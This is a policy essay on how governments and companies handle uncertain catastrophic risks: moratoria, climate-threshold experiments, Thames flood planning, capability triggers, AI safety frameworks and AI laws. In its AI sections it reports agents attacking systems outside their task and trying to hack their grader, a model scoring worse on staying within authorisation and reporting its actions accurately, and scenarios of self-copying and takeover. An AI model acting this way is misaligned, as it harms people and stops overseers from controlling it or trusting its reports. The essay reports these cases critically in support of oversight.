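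Whether inspectors can detect a violation depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply they are embedded in armed forces and the civilian economy. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more monitoring a treaty needs. An article in War on the Rocks applies this to biology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and where an inspector may also see valuable trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. The article attributes this partly to political disputes, such as those over export controls, and says the nature of the equipment made these disputes worse. It places the large computing clusters that train AI models between the easy and hard cases for verification.

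Preparation time determines whether delay is useful. Suppose new vaccine factories take six years to build and experts expect the danger in four. A moratorium that delays the danger by two years leaves enough time to build them if construction starts now. If the government responds to the moratorium by starting construction two years later, the factories will still be two years late. Where preparation takes only weeks, a written plan and a contract with a supplier may be enough, and the government can hold most of the money until it is needed.

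A company can recall a medical device if it proves faulty, so a regulator can reasonably let a few hospitals try it first. But nobody can reliably recall an organism that breeds in the wild, and even a small first release may become a full one, so early trials have to take place in containment.

The answers often conflict. For the lethal microbe, the answer on survival favours a ban, but many countries would have to comply and a small laboratory is hard to detect. The ban is still worth keeping because it deters most scientists and gives the police grounds to act, but it should be combined with tools that work even when someone ignores it, such as screening of DNA orders and disease surveillance. The answer on survival mainly shows how much effort the risk deserves, while the answers on chokepoints, compliance and visibility show which tools are likely to work.

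### When people react to the rules

Suppose 100 laboratories work openly on a dangerous microbe, each with a 0.1% chance of an escape per year. On average there is one escape every ten years. A government then bans the work. Ninety laboratories stop, but ten continue in secret without safety inspectors, each with a 2% chance of an escape per year. The ban has doubled the average rate of escapes, to one every five years.

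Rowell and Wiener (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, call such dangers "reactive" risks. The two law professors wrote the paper for *The Next Frontier*, a project of the GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University. They regard both a technology and its regulation as bundles of opportunities and risks. They identify four features that emerging technologies often have, and recommend a response to each:

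- Regulators know little at first. Rowell and Wiener recommend adaptive regulation as the default, which means that regulators plan from the start to learn and to revise the rules. They should, for example, look back at what a rule has done.
- The technology keeps changing. Regulators should therefore review the rules periodically and update them in sequence, instead of trying to write a final version.
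- Extreme outcomes are possible, both good and bad. Regulators should first specify what these outcomes are, then use methods such as scenario planning to imagine them before they happen.
- People react to regulation, for instance by circumventing it or through a political backlash. Regulators should therefore combine prevention with adaptation, which Rowell and Wiener describe as coping or coexistence.

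Drug policy is one example of coping. Many governments that ban heroin also pay for clean needles and overdose treatment, because they know some people will use the drug anyway. For the laboratories, a government might replace the ban with a licence that most of them would accept, and stockpile treatments in case of an escape.

Adaptive regulation is a sensible default where mistakes are small enough to learn from, but it is less useful against a danger that could do irreversible damage before the first review. The response to extreme outcomes is supposed to cover that case, but describing a catastrophe in a scenario does not settle whether to ban the activity that could cause it. Reviews can also give companies a reason not to look for evidence of harm if they expect it to bring stricter rules, so regulators may have to collect the evidence themselves or make companies report it.

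### Can many actors prevent a catastrophe together?

When prevention requires many actors, each may hope that the others will do enough. Economists have tested this in games about climate change, in which a group has to pay enough into a common fund to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, divided 500 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Players made non-binding pledges before buying their chips. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only the range from which a computer would later choose it.

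| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that did not make themselves safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, but every group failed when the range was only ten chips wider.

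Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp change between those two ranges. Suppose the other nine players have bought enough chips for the group to be completely safe if the tenth player does the same. Buying one fewer expensive chip saves that player €0.95 (the price minus the €0.05 the chip would pay back). If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, the missing chip creates a 10% chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so a selfish player buys the chip. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the chance is only 5% and the expected loss €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money. The saving equals the expected loss when the range is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

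When the range falls on the narrow side of this line, the players have a coordination problem, and each wants to contribute as long as the others do. When it is wider, they have a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed. In the game with the widest range, each player would have gone home with €30 if everyone had bought every chip they could, but with only €16 if nobody had bought any.

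Barrett and Dannenberg add that, according to theory and earlier experiments, uncertainty about the size of the loss does not reduce cooperation the way uncertainty about the threshold's location does. Research that locates a threshold may therefore increase cooperation more than research that measures the damage beyond it, provided everyone already agrees the damage would be very large.

Governments can respond to each other over many years, and they may learn more as they approach a threshold. The experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore had 240 participants play a game in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Halfway through,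 some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

| What the players knew | Average total paid in | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold was $120 | $119 | 90% |
| It was between $0 and $240 | $101 | 42% |
| The same, then a wide warning: $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| The same, then a narrow warning: $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

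The increase from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant. With only ten groups in each condition, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six if the warning had no effect. The evidence that the narrow warning changed behaviour is stronger, because groups that received it paid in significantly more during the second half than groups that received no warning.

The wide warning looks slightly harmful because it lowered the chance that a given contribution would be enough. A group that pays in $100 has a 42% chance of being safe if the threshold could be anywhere up to $240, but only a 22% chance if it lies between $84 and $156. Groups that got this warning paid in slightly more than groups without one, but the increase was not significant and was too small to offset the lower chance of being safe.

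Even after the narrow warning, only a fifth of the groups paid in the $132, or $22 each, that would have made them safe. Most aimed for about $120, accepting roughly an even chance of disaster to save about $2 a player.

Hurlstone, White and Newell also varied how much groups had to pay in a larger experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. When safety cost half of a group's money, every group that knew the threshold paid enough, as did 80% of those that did not. When it cost three quarters, the figures fell to 64% and 28%. So groups that know the threshold may still not pay enough when staying below it is expensive.

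Other groups in that experiment started with the cheaper target and were warned halfway through that the threshold was probably at the expensive one. Only 28% of them reached the expensive target after a moderately precise warning, and 36% after a very precise one. Neither rate was significantly higher than that of groups that had faced the expensive, uncertain target from the start. Timing was part of the difficulty, because a group needed 150 tokens in all and could pay in at most 100 in the last five rounds. A group that had paid 50 by the time of the warning had to pay the maximum in every remaining round.

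These games differ from real negotiations in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. The players knew the range of the threshold and the size of the loss, whereas governments facing deep uncertainty may agree on neither. They started with equal amounts of money, risked only small sums, and did not answer to voters or industries. They also could not punish anyone who failed to pay, or buy protection for themselves alone. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that the amounts in such a game are extremely difficult to match to the real climate, so the percentages are not forecasts of what governments will do.

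The broader finding that vague thresholds motivate people poorly has some support outside the laboratory. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), a review in *Nature Climate Change*, draws on several social-science frameworks and concludes that deep uncertainty makes the idea of tipping points ineffective for triggering action. A technology with a steady hazard rate may be an even harder case, because its developers have no threshold to stay below. Each bit of restraint lowers the risk slightly for everyone, and no single bit is decisive.

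Governments can add the penalties that the games left out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts members' trade with non-members in the substances it controls. Suppose that staying out of a treaty saves a country 3 units, but each member that stops trading with it costs it 0.5 units. The country will stay out if the treaty has four members, because it loses only 2 units in trade, but will join if there are eight, because it would otherwise lose 4. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared goal creates, at best, a coordination game, in which countries may all join or may all stay out while waiting for others. Penalties also require somebody to detect the violation, so they would do little against a hidden laboratory.

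### Who gains from prevention and who gains from preparation

*Climate change in a public goods game* (Hasson, Löfgren and Visser, 2010) used an experiment to study the choice between cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. Cutting emissions is a public good because every country benefits, whether or not it contributed, while adaptation in the game is a private good because it benefits only the country that pays for it.

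Suppose ten countries can each spend 3 on either prevention or a sea wall. Prevention bought by one country saves all ten countries 1 each, while a wall saves its owner 4. Each country gains 1 from building its own wall and loses 2 from its own purchase of prevention, so countries that consider only their own interests may all build walls. Each would then be better off by 1. If all ten bought prevention instead, each would save 10 at a cost of 3 and be better off by 7.

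The same incentives apply to companies. A developer that delays a dangerous product bears all the cost of the delay, while everyone shares the safety. But a bank that fixes its software protects its own accounts from theft, whatever other banks do. Governments can therefore often set standards for this kind of preparation, leave the rest to those who benefit, and use their authority for prevention.

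But some prevention avoids free-riding. A laboratory that prevents leaks protects its own staff first, and a large country might deflect an asteroid for its own sake. The benefits of much preparation, however, are shared. A national system for detecting new diseases helps every hospital, and a repair to widely used free software helps thousands of companies, whether or not they paid for it. No single hospital or company has enough reason to pay for these, so they usually depend on governments, and politicians may have little to gain from them either.

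### Why shared preparation is underfunded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but on average did not respond to preparedness spending. Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in total. Healy and Malhotra argue that voters' behaviour leads governments to spend too little on preparedness.

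They suggest several reasons why voters might behave this way. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness mostly pays for shared goods such as flood protection and firefighter training. Relief also arrives at once and makes the news, but a flood barrier may not prove useful until years after the president who paid for it has left office. Even then, nobody can observe how bad the flood would have been without the barrier, so its success is easy to miss.

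Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not care about prevention. They use "prevention" for any spending before a disaster, including preparedness. In their national surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more of it, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. People may support prevention in surveys and vote differently, but state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures did.

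The two studies are compatible if voters value preparedness but seldom hear about it. Survey respondents are told that a choice exists, whereas someone voting for president may not know that the government raised a flood barrier. Gilens and colleagues point to this lack of publicity, and to research that found state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than preparedness. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicize their preparations, so voters don't hear of them and can't reward them.

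If lack of publicity is the main problem, governments could publish the results of emergency exercises or keep a public registry of response plans that shows which risks have none. If voters would ignore the information anyway, it would be better to protect preparedness funding from annual budget negotiations, for example with a fund that lasts several electoral terms or a levy on the companies whose products create the risk. Preparing for a new technology would probably still win less support than preparing for floods, because many people who live by a river remember the last flood, and nobody has yet seen a quantum computer break a bank's encryption.

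## Writing plans that change course on agreed evidence

The California water agency's plan to review its supplies every five years, and to take further steps if necessary, is an example of an adaptive pathway. Planners using this approach begin with steps worth taking in most futures that also keep later options open. They then choose what to monitor and agree in advance on triggers, which are observable conditions that each set off a stated change of policy. A government that cannot settle how to divide its effort between prevention and preparation can start with a modest amount of each and agree on what evidence would lead it to add more of either.

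### Flood defences for a sea that may rise faster

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, closes them when a North Sea storm or an unusually high tide threatens the city. The barrier is part of a network that includes 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and protects about 1.4 million people. The sea is rising, but nobody knows how fast it will rise later in the century. For this reason, the agency has followed an adaptive plan called Thames Estuary 2100 since 2012.

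The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the end of the century. The agency could upgrade the existing barrier, with or without four areas of marsh to store flood water. It could build a new barrier at either of two sites downstream, with one set of gates or with two sets and locks for ships. Or it could add a second set of gates and locks to the existing barrier. It does not have to choose until 2040. Meanwhile, it maintains the barrier and raises the walls in stages. To keep every option open, it also aims to secure the right to the land each would need, because land along the estuary is in high demand. Some of that land will turn out to be unnecessary.

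The agency has fixed the required heights but may change the deadlines. Some walls upstream of the barrier, for example, have to be about 50 centimetres higher by 2050. If the sea rises faster than expected, the work will be due sooner. Landowners and councils can therefore agree on what to build without agreeing on a climate forecast.

The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out a schedule for reviewing indicators every five years and updating the plan every ten. The indicators include sea level, the number of homes, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. Brand and Haigh, who describe a tool for projecting closures, explain that they must average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. Raising the walls upstream reduces closures because the agency can leave the gates open for more tides.

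The first full review changed the plan considerably. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the deadline for the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a barrier from 2050 to 2040. The agency moved the second date to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. It also now allows 10 to 15 years for planning the downstream walls, up from 5. In 2012 it favoured two of the options, but by 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options were closer together, so it was fortunate that the others were still available.

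Even the new deadline of 2040 may be too late. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior agency officials expected the barrier to need replacing between 2050 and 2060, instead of 2070, because heavier use had worn out the gates faster. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that construction could take up to 30 years. If it takes that long, work begun in 2040 would finish only in 2070, and a barrier needed between 2050 and 2060 would have to be started between 2020 and 2030. If the officials are right, the agency should choose almost at once, but it has not yet found a way to pay for a new barrier. IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* puts the price at £20 billion or more.

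### How early a trigger must fire

A trigger must fire at least as early as the response takes to build. Suppose that a dangerous capability doubles every 3.6 months, the pace METR found for the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and that a defence takes 12 months. In that time the capability doubles 3.3 times, which multiplies it by about ten. The trigger therefore belongs at about one tenth of the dangerous level. In general,

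trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−L/D),

where L is the lead time and D is the doubling time.

| Lead time | Trigger if the capability doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% of the dangerous level | 74% |
| 12 months | 10% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1% | 9% |

A planner who expected a doubling time of seven months would set the trigger for a 12-month defence at 30%. If the true doubling time was 3.6 months, that trigger would give only about six months' warning. The lead time also has to include the time needed to notice the sign and decide how to respond. If testers measure the capability every three months and a ministry takes another three to respond, the lead time for the same defence can reach 18 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger then drops to about 3%.

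Measurement error means the trigger has to be lower still. If the true capability is double the measured one, the trigger fires one doubling late and the builders lose 3.6 of their 12 months. To guard against that, they would have to halve the trigger to 5%. Errors can also be larger. The 12-hour time horizon that surprised the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had a confidence interval that ran up to 66 hours. If the true value were 66 hours, the trigger would fire nearly nine months late. Guarding against that would require a trigger below 2%, which would give almost 21 months' warning if the central estimate proved right.

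Early triggers waste less money when the first step is cheap. Suppose engineers spend the first six of the 12 months designing the defence, for a tenth of its total cost. They can start designing when the capability is at 10% of the dangerous level and wait until 31% to start building. If progress stops at 20%, the government loses only the cost of the design.

Prevention and preparation usually need different triggers. A company can withhold a product within a day, so its trigger can sit just below the dangerous level if it can measure the capability accurately. Building vaccine factories and training staff take years, so the trigger for them has to come much earlier. But at 1% of the dangerous level a capability may look harmless, and few finance ministers would pay for a defence against it. A government whose preparations take two years or more should probably begin without waiting for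 a warning sign. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it doesn't help with an ability that appears suddenly in a larger model.

### The triggers AI companies set for themselves

Several AI companies have adopted safety frameworks built from if-then rules. If a model reaches a stated capability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before continuing. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clear internal triggers, and that these frameworks contain firm commitments to halt work or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards.

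OpenAI acted on such a rule in the summer of 2026. Its framework sets a "Critical" level of hacking ability for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out this level for its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1 the company had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, with stronger protections against harmful use.

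Acting on "cannot rule out" is a sensible response to measurement error because OpenAI does not wait for proof. But the first public warning came only 27 days before the release, which gave OpenAI time to strengthen its own product. Twenty-seven days was far too short for a water company that needed a year to replace vulnerable software, so it had to rely on OpenAI's protections to keep attackers from using the model.

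Later that month, OpenAI made a decision with a greater commercial cost, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions accurately. The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. The company held to its standard even though doing so risked losing customers, which is better evidence of commitment than a published framework.

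In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision but objects that OpenAI made it. Companies have strong financial reasons to release their best model, and a rival with the same test results might have released theirs. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

Comparing each model with the last one can also let the standard drift. Jackson also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that GPT-6 Astra, the released model, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A new model could therefore match its predecessor and still behave worse than models from a year ago. A fixed standard, like the wall heights on the Thames, would prevent this.

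In February 2026, Anthropic instead loosened its commitments by dropping its unilateral promises to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Mengesha notes that Anthropic already allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them. He considers that rule admirably open and conditional, but points out that it relaxes commitments and does nothing to limit harm.

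The argument has some merit. If a rival is three months behind, a pause by the leader delays the danger by at most three months. But every leading developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none of them pauses. A company that feared pausing alone could have promised to stop if its main rivals did. That would have kept a trigger for stopping and given the rivals a reason to join. In November 2026 more than a thousand people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed training a model, so it may still pause, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance when it will.

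### Whether the measurements can be trusted

Even a company that intends to honour its triggers can miss one if its tests are poor. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that misalignment, meaning AI models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

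This matters for a trigger because limited capability is the protection most likely to disappear. If the safeguards provided most of the protection, the company could make its models more capable and keep the risk about the same. Because the protection comes mainly from limited capability, an unchanged set of tests could keep giving reassuring results while that protection weakened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

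Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers cannot know how many unfavourable reviews a company would have let through. This review, however, was critical enough to suggest that Anthropic did not use its power to avoid embarrassment.

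A later review with much more access raised a more specific doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. That finding would be enough to activate the trigger under a "cannot rule out" rule like OpenAI's, but not under a rule that requires a positive finding. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months after the date it assessed. At the pace METR reports for software tasks, a capability would have doubled in that time.

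Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. A company should change a threshold if it learns that the threshold measured the wrong thing. But when the same company sets the threshold, measures against it and revises it, outsiders need to see the result under both the old and new thresholds. METR adds that much of the evidence from inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. More access therefore does not always produce a clear answer, and the parties have to agree beforehand on what to do if the evidence is unclear.

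### Triggers in law

Several American states now require large AI developers to disclose their rules and report failures. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for critical safety incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

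At METR's reported pace, a capability grows by about 10% in 15 days and tenfold in the year between audits. The reporting deadlines are therefore short enough to be useful. An annual audit can check whether a company followed its procedures, but it will often come too late to catch a threshold being crossed. The laws also largely let companies choose their own triggers. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer the law covers.

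The European Union postponed some of the rules in its AI Act before they took effect. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, were to meet new duties from August 2026 or August 2027. An amendment moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first duties were due.

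The delay can be read as learning, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and duties that nobody knows how to meet protect few people. But companies had been asking for a delay, and the fact that the rules were not ready is no evidence that the dangers had receded. The European Commission's original proposal would have started the duties once the standards and other support were available, with the later dates as a backstop, but the final amendment has only the dates. The original condition would have been a real trigger, though a poor one, because anyone who delayed the standards would also have delayed the law.

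Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, wants legislators to go further and pass laws today that would take effect only under stated conditions. If job losses mounted, one set of laws would provide extra unemployment benefits or raise taxes on the rich. If employment grew, another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Restrictions on AI models could tighten as the models became more powerful. Skladany considers the companies' own if-then pledges insufficient because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties, and let private firms decide what is safe enough. He also argues that companies would benefit from knowing in advance how the law would change in response to their actions.

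Such statutes work best where the response is appropriate whatever caused the sign. Unemployment benefits help people laid off in an ordinary recession as much as those replaced by software, so the law can use the unemployment rate without proof that AI was responsible. A restriction on AI needs that proof, and the parties will argue about it at length. Benchmarks are easier to measure, but a company just below a legal limit would have a strong reason to keep its test score there while improving the model in other ways. A sliding scale weakens that incentive because a slightly higher score brings only a slightly stricter rule.

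### Responses filed before the crisis

Companies' frameworks mostly end at the decision to withhold or protect a model. Mengesha argues that they neglect what everyone else should do when that fails. For instance, the frameworks include no clear response to AI agents committing crimes on a large scale, or to a model that copies itself off a company's computers but cannot improve itself further.

He gives several reasons for the omission. Crisis planning, like other shared preparation, invites free-riding. Vague plans leave managers free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. Useful triggers also take a lot of work to design, and their data must be kept current, or a live warning system becomes an occasional check.

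Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and test them in exercises, and could keep sensitive parts confidential.

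Suppose that an AI agent starts shutting down hospital computers. The AI company plans to alert the government once it has confirmed the cause. The cloud provider plans to disconnect the agent when the government asks. The government plans to ask only after the hospitals have moved to backup systems, and the hospitals plan to use backups that run on the same cloud provider. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but someone who read all four would notice within an afternoon that together they could leave the agent running or take down the backups with it.

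Mengesha suggests that disclosure, even without legal commitment, may substantially improve coordination. It would help in the hospital example, where everyone wants the same result, but it is less promising where acting is expensive. Most players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games broke their pledges when the location of the threshold was very uncertain, and a registry of what each company intends to do would not reduce that uncertainty.

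He therefore adds incentives. Companies could post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their declared trigger was met. If withdrawing a model would cost a company $300 million, and the authority had a 50% chance of detecting and proving a failure to act, the bond would have to exceed $600 million to make withdrawing cheaper on average. A company that writes its own trigger can also protect its bond by choosing a condition that will almost never be met. Bonds do little for public agencies, since a forfeited bond would only move taxpayers' money from one account to another.

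The proposed rewards for good plans, including lighter regulation, access to public computing power and eligibility for government contracts, have drawbacks. Lighter regulation would trade prevention for preparation, a poor exchange if the plan fails in practice. More computing power could help a developer reach the dangerous capability sooner. Government contracts seem safer, at least if a company's score depends on how it performs in unannounced drills rather than how well it writes its plan. Mengesha warns that companies may file detailed plans they cannot carry out, and that officials may mistake a full registry for readiness. His minimum version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so a government could try it in one sector before paying for the rest.

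### How trigger plans fail

| Failure | How it shows | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is vague | People who accept the same data disagree about whether it has fired | A number, and a rule for doubtful cases |
| Nobody owns the response | The trigger fires and each body waits for another | A named official with a budget and a deadline |
| There are too many false alarms | Officials ignore warnings or keep raising the threshold | Cheap first steps, and a second measurement before expensive ones |
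| The parties renegotiate under pressure | The threshold or date moves shortly before it would bind | Changes only at scheduled reviews, with published reasons |

The London plan has had the first two problems. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) promised to consider other options if projections "increase significantly", which is open to argument, unlike 50 closures a year. Its partners also complained that they did not know who was responsible for what, and the 2023 update assigned the tasks more clearly. But Rosanes reports that some in the agency doubt the upstream walls are feasible, because so many landowners have to take part.

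False alarms are harder to judge, because even a good trigger will produce some. If a response costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worth making if more than one alarm in ten is real. After eight false alarms, an official will find the plan difficult to defend, even though it may be working as intended. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. Publishing the expected rate of false alarms at the start would at least let people compare it with the actual rate.

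A rule against all renegotiation would stop parties from backing out of their commitments, but it would also stop them from changing the plan when they learn something new. If the parties to the London plan had refused to reopen it in 2023, they would still plan to choose a new barrier in 2050, although officials now estimate that they may already need it by then.

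## Artificial intelligence: restricting capabilities or building resilience

Governments can respond to dangerous AI by restricting the most capable models or by helping society withstand the harm they might do. AI poses at least three dangers, and the best response is not the same for all of them, though supporters of each approach often write as if there were only one. Somebody may use a model to break into computers or to make a dangerous microbe. AI systems may also pursue aims that nobody gave them, and people may be unable to stop them, which researchers call loss of control.

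### Three hazards

| Hazard | Could society absorb it? | Is there a chokepoint? | How long does defence take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Usually, though an attack on hospitals or power stations could kill many people | Only while a few companies have the capable models | Days to write a repair, months or years to install it everywhere |
| Biological misuse | An ordinary outbreak, at great cost; perhaps not the worst engineered microbe | Yes, in materials, equipment and DNA orders | Months for stockpiles, years for vaccine factories |
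| Loss of control | Yes, if people can still switch the system off; otherwise no | Yes, for now, in the huge computing clusters that train the leading models | Nobody knows |

The chokepoint for cyberattack is temporary. At first, a new model runs only on its developer's computers, so the developer can choose who uses it. Later, another developer builds a similar model and may publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision.

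The best place to block biological misuse is outside the AI. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that an attacker with perfect instructions still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to put into words. Whichever model the attacker used, a government can control some of these steps, for instance by having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA.

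Losses of control can be small. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Society might recover even from that, but it could not recover from AI systems that had permanently taken over its governments and armies, because nobody would be in a position to organise the recovery.

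### The case for resilience

A restriction on a dangerous AI capability has to keep working as the capability gets cheaper to develop. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required by 2024. A licensing system that began with a handful of companies would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps private citizens.

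In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why falling computing requirements undermine some policies more than others. Regulators can track the most advanced models by monitoring the largest computing clusters, because those models always need them. But to stop terrorists from getting help with smallpox, regulators have to control a fixed level of ability, which takes less computing to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

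Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of capable models (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy), and building in safeguards against misuse. Toner accepts that each measure may be useful for a while, but she objects to the goal of permanently keeping a capability from spreading.

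Toner would use such measures to gain time. The adaptation buffer is the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. In that time, governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, stockpile protective equipment, and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer. Better forecasts also help, because defenders can start preparing before the capability appears.

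Bernardi and colleagues group defences by when they interrupt the harm. Some avoid harmful use, some defend against it when it happens, and some remedy the damage. Suppose that criminals use AI to write 1,000 fraudulent emails to companies' staff, that 10% of these give them access to a company's files, and that each break-in costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. If companies hide their staff's contact details, the criminals may send only 700 emails. Better filters might halve the success rate to 5%, and keeping sensitive files separate might halve the cost of each break-in. Together, these measures would reduce the total to $17.5 million without restricting the AI model.

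"Avoid" measures are partly preventive. Criminal penalties and tighter limits on access to staff details make an attack less likely, so they count as adaptation only if the event being adapted to is the spread of the AI model. The overlap is plainer for loss of control, because a rule that keeps AI out of the most important decisions makes the loss of control itself less likely.

Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train models, it can fail all at once, and the damage will be worse if governments have neglected other defences. They also think effective enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive, with limits on open-weight models and perhaps on researchers moving between countries.

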